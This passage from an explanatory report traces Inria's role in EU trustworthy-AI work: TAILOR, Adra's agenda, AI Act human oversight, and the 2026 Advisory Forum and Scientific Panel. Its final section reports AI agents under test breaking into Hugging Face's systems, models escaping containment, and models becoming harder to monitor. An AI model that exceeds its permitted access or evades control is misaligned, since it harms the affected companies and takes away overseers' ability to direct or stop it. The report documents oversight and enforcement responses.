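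The number of joint articles is the smallest figure but the most informative, because TAILOR's main purpose was to connect groups that had been working separately. A single laboratory might have written its articles without the network. Joint articles are better evidence of collaboration through the network, but some co-authors may have worked together before, and there is no earlier figure for comparison.

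Fourteen is low for 54 partners, but joint research often takes more than 18 months to reach publication, and the pandemic prevented TAILOR from holding any project meetings in person during this time. Its fund for research visits was of little use while people could not travel.

The figures don't measure trustworthiness. An A-level article has passed a demanding review, but its method may never be used in a working product. The totals also combine Inria's articles with those of other partners, so they can't be used to judge how productive Inria was in the network.

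For the later years, the European Commission credits the first generation of networks, which included TAILOR, with close to 4,000 publications, but it gives no separate figure for TAILOR or for joint work.

TAILOR also produced a handbook of trustworthy AI, an encyclopaedia of technical terms for students, researchers and non-experts. In CORDIS's *Paving the way for AI we can trust*, Francesca Pratesi of Italy's National Research Council said that the field lacked common terms and definitions. The Commission later listed a handbook of trustworthy AI among the networks' success stories.

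### Did later research agendas use the roadmap?

TAILOR intended its roadmap to guide the Commission's research programmes after the project ended. In AIhub's *The TAILOR roadmap for trustworthy AI* (2022), Heintz complained that the legal specialists who draft many AI laws lack expert knowledge of AI, and argued that researchers should provide it.

AI on Demand, an EU-funded platform for AI researchers, presents the roadmap as a first version. Its authors had described the second version as the final one, but it is unclear whether they ever finished it. TAILOR also worked on a joint research agenda with five other networks, including ELSA. TAILOR and ELISE, another of the first networks, led this work with support from VISION, in which Inria was a partner.

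The Commission considers the joint agenda a "significant contribution" to the research roadmap of the AI, Data and Robotics Association (Adra), which advises the Commission on what to fund. This is a documented way for TAILOR's ideas to reach EU funding advice. But AI on Demand describes the joint agenda as a complement to the networks' own agendas, so the Commission's praise doesn't show that the contribution came from TAILOR's own roadmap.

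Heintz also co-edited Adra's current agenda, *Strategic Research, Innovation, and Deployment Agenda 2025-2027* (Heintz, Belbachir and Curry, 2026), and Schoenauer contributed to it. They probably drew on their earlier work.

Still, the priorities had changed. The agenda has six main funding themes, which Adra calls "big tickets", and none of their titles mentions combining learning, optimisation and reasoning. One theme is effective and trustworthy general-purpose technology, and another is tools for complying with regulation. The 2024 joint agenda had already added a priority on safe and reliable foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks.

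The TAILOR roadmap includes a section on foundation models because they had become much more prominent since the project proposal. On this evidence, TAILOR's general concern with trustworthiness carried over into the later agendas, while its central technical premise became less prominent. The overlap in people is clear, but it is much harder to trace any particular recommendation to Schoenauer and Milano's text.

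### Inria in Adra and Adra-e

Adra is the private side of a public-private partnership with the Commission, as BDVA had been for big data. Ufuk Avrupa's *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Robotics* dates Adra's foundation to 21 May 2021 and its agreement with the Commission to 23 June. Adra's five founders were BDVA, CLAIRE, ELLIS, the European AI association EurAI and the robotics association euRobotics. According to CLAIRE, the two sides agreed to invest €2.6 billion together.

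Inria was close to Adra from the beginning. The VISION report connects Inria to four of Adra's five founders, all except EurAI. These connections are through other associations and don't show that Inria had a vote in Adra's decisions.

The research agenda is better evidence of actual work. Two of its 19 named contributors, Schoenauer and Emmanuel Vincent, are from Inria, but none of its three editors or the ten members of its reference group are. The version they contributed to is dated January 2026, a year into the period it covers. Its suggested citation is still dated February 2024, so it is probably an update of an older text, and the two may have contributed well before 2026.

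The EU-funded project Adra-e supported Adra from July 2022 to June 2025, according to the University of Galway's *Adra-e project*. One of its jobs was to help update the research agenda, and Adra-e's *Actionable recommendations and support for updating the SRIDA 2* (2025) sets out a method for doing so. The agenda acknowledges this support, but lists Schoenauer and Vincent as Inria contributors, not as members of the Adra-e team.

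## Inria and the AI Act's advisory bodies in 2026

Unlike the expert group's voluntary Guidelines, the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, is binding. In June 2026 the Commission appointed two permanent bodies to advise on applying the Act. Inria has a seat on one of them, the Advisory Forum, according to Sorbonne University, which also has a seat. It is less clear whether anyone from Inria sits on the other, the Scientific Panel.

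### How the Act uses the Guidelines

The AI Act mentions the Guidelines in its recitals, the numbered explanations before the articles, which help courts interpret the law but impose no duties of their own. *Recital 27*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists all seven of the expert group's requirements but calls them "non-binding ethical principles". This label slightly lowers their status, because the Act uses "requirements" for what companies must do by law. The group had used "principles" for its four ethical starting points and "requirements" for the seven things a system should satisfy.

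The legislators also wrote in *Recital 7*, published by the European Commission, that the common rules for high-risk AI systems should take the Guidelines into account. Nathalie Smuha, who had coordinated the expert group, noted that regulators elsewhere mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations, while the EU "opted for binding rules instead" (Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*).

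Human oversight is the first of the seven requirements in the Guidelines and the subject of Article 14 of the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight* describes the aim as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse.

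The Act treats the scoring of people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so a loan officer at a bank that uses a lending model would have to be able to understand the model's limits, notice when she is relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse its decision. With ALTAI, the expert group's checklist, the bank could have answered a question about oversight and filed the answer, whereas under Article 14 a public authority can check whether the oversight works.

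But the article covers only high-risk systems. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The first date is more than eight years after the group published its Guidelines.

The article also leaves a lot open. Arnaud Latil, the lawyer who represents Sorbonne University on the Advisory Forum, asked in an interview with the university what human oversight means "in a line of code or an industrial process". He said that overly rigid rules will stifle innovation, but that if oversight is a mere formality, Europe will fail to live up to the values it claims to uphold. Much of the answer will come from technical standards, on which the Forum has a say.

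### The two bodies

The European Commission announced both appointments on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. The bodies advise its AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models. The Forum also advises the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives.

| | Scientific Panel | Advisory Forum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | Article 68 | Article 67 |
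| Members | 60 experts | 174 selected members, plus five permanent ones |
| Term | Two years, renewable | Two years, renewable once |
| Main subject | General-purpose AI models and their risks | The whole Act, including standards |
| Strongest power | Sending the AI Office an alert that it must assess | A right to be heard when the Commission prepares requests for standards |
| Staff of AI companies | Not eligible | Eligible |

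The Panel's main advantage over the old expert group is its power to issue alerts. A "qualified alert" warns the AI Office of a systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause across the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the members to vote for an alert, or at least 31 when all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office must then process the alert within two weeks. It can demand information from the company, have the model evaluated, require changes, or close the alert without acting.

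Panel members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a company, though the AI Office can refuse. The member in charge of the task needs the support of a third of the Panel, or 20 members, and has to show that the task is impossible without the documents.

The Commission pays members for tasks that the AI Office requests. Members may also start an alert on their own initiative, but the regulation covers only their expenses for that work.

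The Forum is broader and has less direct influence. It can set up sub-groups and write opinions when the Commission or the AI Board asks for them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026), the Commission must consult the Forum, among others, before asking the European standards bodies to write a standard and when drafting "common specifications", the Commission's own technical rules. Three of those standards bodies are permanent members, along with the EU agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity.

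### Inria's seat on the Forum

The evidence for Inria's seat is Sorbonne University's announcement on 9 June 2026 that it had joined the Forum "alongside Inria and the CEA" (Sorbonne University, 2026). The CEA is the French atomic energy commission, which also does research on AI. Latil gave a longer list in his interview that also included CNRS and the University of Rennes.

Sorbonne is the only French university chosen according to the announcement, but one of two according to the interview. The interview is probably right, since it names the other university. Both accounts include Inria, so the discrepancy is no reason to doubt its seat.

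The seat most likely belongs to the institute. Latil described the Forum as a body of 174 organisations and said the university had been selected, with him as its representative. If the same holds for Inria, the seat is a firmer institutional role than Boujemaa's vice-chairmanship. Neither Sorbonne account names Inria's representative.

Inria has had little time to contribute anything. The Forum held its first meeting on 19 June and its second on 16 November, when members adopted their rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, the co-chairs are Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, who represents the non-commercial members, and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese company Starkdata, who represents the commercial ones. Members then discussed AI companions or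 AI agents in small groups. The Commission's account doesn't attribute views to particular members or mention Inria.

Inria's past work would be most useful on standards. Inria led the writing of the TAILOR roadmap, which called for ways to measure whether a system complies with the Guidelines. A standard on human oversight needs such a measure. Latil expected sub-groups on standards for high-risk uses, on regulatory sandboxes (where companies test products under relaxed rules) and on coordination between the EU and national authorities. It is not yet clear which of these Inria will join.

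### Criticism of the late start

Civil society groups had wanted the Forum much sooner. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which has a staff member on the Forum, published a critical account, *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026). The Commission finished selecting members nine months after applications closed. In April 2026 ECNL brought together more than 35 organisations and researchers to call on the AI Office to make the Forum a priority.

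ECNL pointed out that, because of the delay, the Forum could not comment on guidelines for prohibited and high-risk systems, or on the AI Omnibus, the amendment that postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The Forum therefore missed the debate on when human oversight should become compulsory. The Panel was also slow to start. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, applications for it closed on 14 September 2025, eight and a half months before the Commission announced the members.

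ECNL also complained about the Forum's balance. It counted 36 members from organisations registered as non-profit, about a fifth of the 174, and asked whether the Forum would become "another lobbying avenue for AI businesses". The Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests, but ECNL's figure can't show whether the Commission achieved it. Universities and public institutes such as Inria are also non-commercial, but ECNL may not have counted them. Trade associations, however, are often registered as non-profits, so groups that defend the public could have fewer than 36 seats.

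In its press release of 1 June, the Commission did not explain the delay. It wrote that the selection was meant to balance gender and geography and provide a good mix of expertise, which doesn't address ECNL's point about business interests. By November the members had settled the rules of procedure and the co-chairs, both of which ECNL had listed as unresolved in July.

### Who sits on the Panel

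The Panel has three French members: Céline Castets-Renard, Raja Chatila and Tom David. The Commission may appoint no more than three nationals of any EU country, or of Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, and should appoint at least one from each if there is a suitable applicant. At least four-fifths of the experts must come from these countries.

The list published by the European Commission fits these rules closely. All 27 member states have at least one national on the Panel, and seven, including France, Germany and Poland, have three. Of the 60 experts, 11 come from outside the EU, one fewer than the rules allow. French applicants were competing for three places, however many good candidates France had, so an absence of Inria researchers would be weak evidence about Inria's standing.

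The limit applies to nationality, not employer, so any Inria researchers on the Panel may not all be among its three French members. The University of Cambridge reported that three current members of one of its research centres are on the Panel: Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who chairs it, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo. They count as Irish, Italian and Spanish respectively. Similarly, an Italian or Romanian member could work at Inria in Paris without taking up a French place.

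The Commission's list gives the panellists' nationalities but not their employers. ELLIS (2026) named the employers of ten panellists who belong to its network, and none is Inria. With the two other Cambridge researchers, this identifies the employers of only 12 of the 60 panellists. The biographies and declarations of interest that the Commission publishes with the list should list any Inria post, though a researcher in a joint team might give only a university.

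An Inria employee on the Panel would not represent Inria, because the Commission appoints panellists in a personal capacity. Panellists also may not delegate their duties. Employers sometimes describe the role differently. TECNALIA (2026), a Spanish research centre, announced that Javier Del Ser would represent it on the Panel and Erkuden Ríos on the Forum. This may be accurate for Ríos, but under the rules Del Ser does not represent TECNALIA.

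Castets-Renard, one of the Panel's French members, co-wrote the 2018 article that described Inria's TransAlgo project. Chatila, another French member, served on the AI HLEG with Fredrik Heintz, one of the Panel's three Swedes. Heintz later coordinated TAILOR, where he worked with Inria's Marc Schoenauer. Some of the same people are therefore still advising the Commission, but these links don't give Inria representation on the Panel.

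Chatila and Heintz serve on the Panel under different conditions than they did on the AI HLEG, which critics had accused industry of dominating. Panel members may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

### The meeting on loss of control

On 9 October 2026, four months after its appointment, the Panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. The meeting was about incidents in which companies had lost control of AI models. Members also discussed whether people can still monitor what models do, and "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems repeatedly build better versions of themselves.

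The best-known incident happened in the summer, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a separate United Nations body, investigated it. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel and also sits on the EU's Scientific Panel, said that three conditions had come together: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The UN experts thought the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that more capable agents could be stopped.

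The EU also faced a legal problem. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it was uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act's duties for general-purpose models mainly apply to models already on the EU market, and a model under test may not be.

After the meeting, the Panel helped write the AI Office's questions to both companies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed. According to Uuk's (2026) news summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also wanted information on reports that new models are harder to monitor. The Panel's help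 with these questions is its first documented effect on enforcement. The Commission mentioned no qualified alert and did not say which members had supplied questions.

The AI HLEG mentioned self-improving AI only in a footnote in 2019, but in 2026 the subject was on the agenda of a body with a legal role in enforcement.

Some outsiders doubt that questions will be enough. In an open letter that Uuk summarised, three organisations and researchers including Stuart Russell argued that the strictest duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU must be able to verify those declarations. ALTAI also had the weakness of relying on self-declaration.

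The Panel met in person for the first time on 23 November and began to plan its own work on evaluations, cyber risk, loss of control, harmful manipulation and other social risks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.
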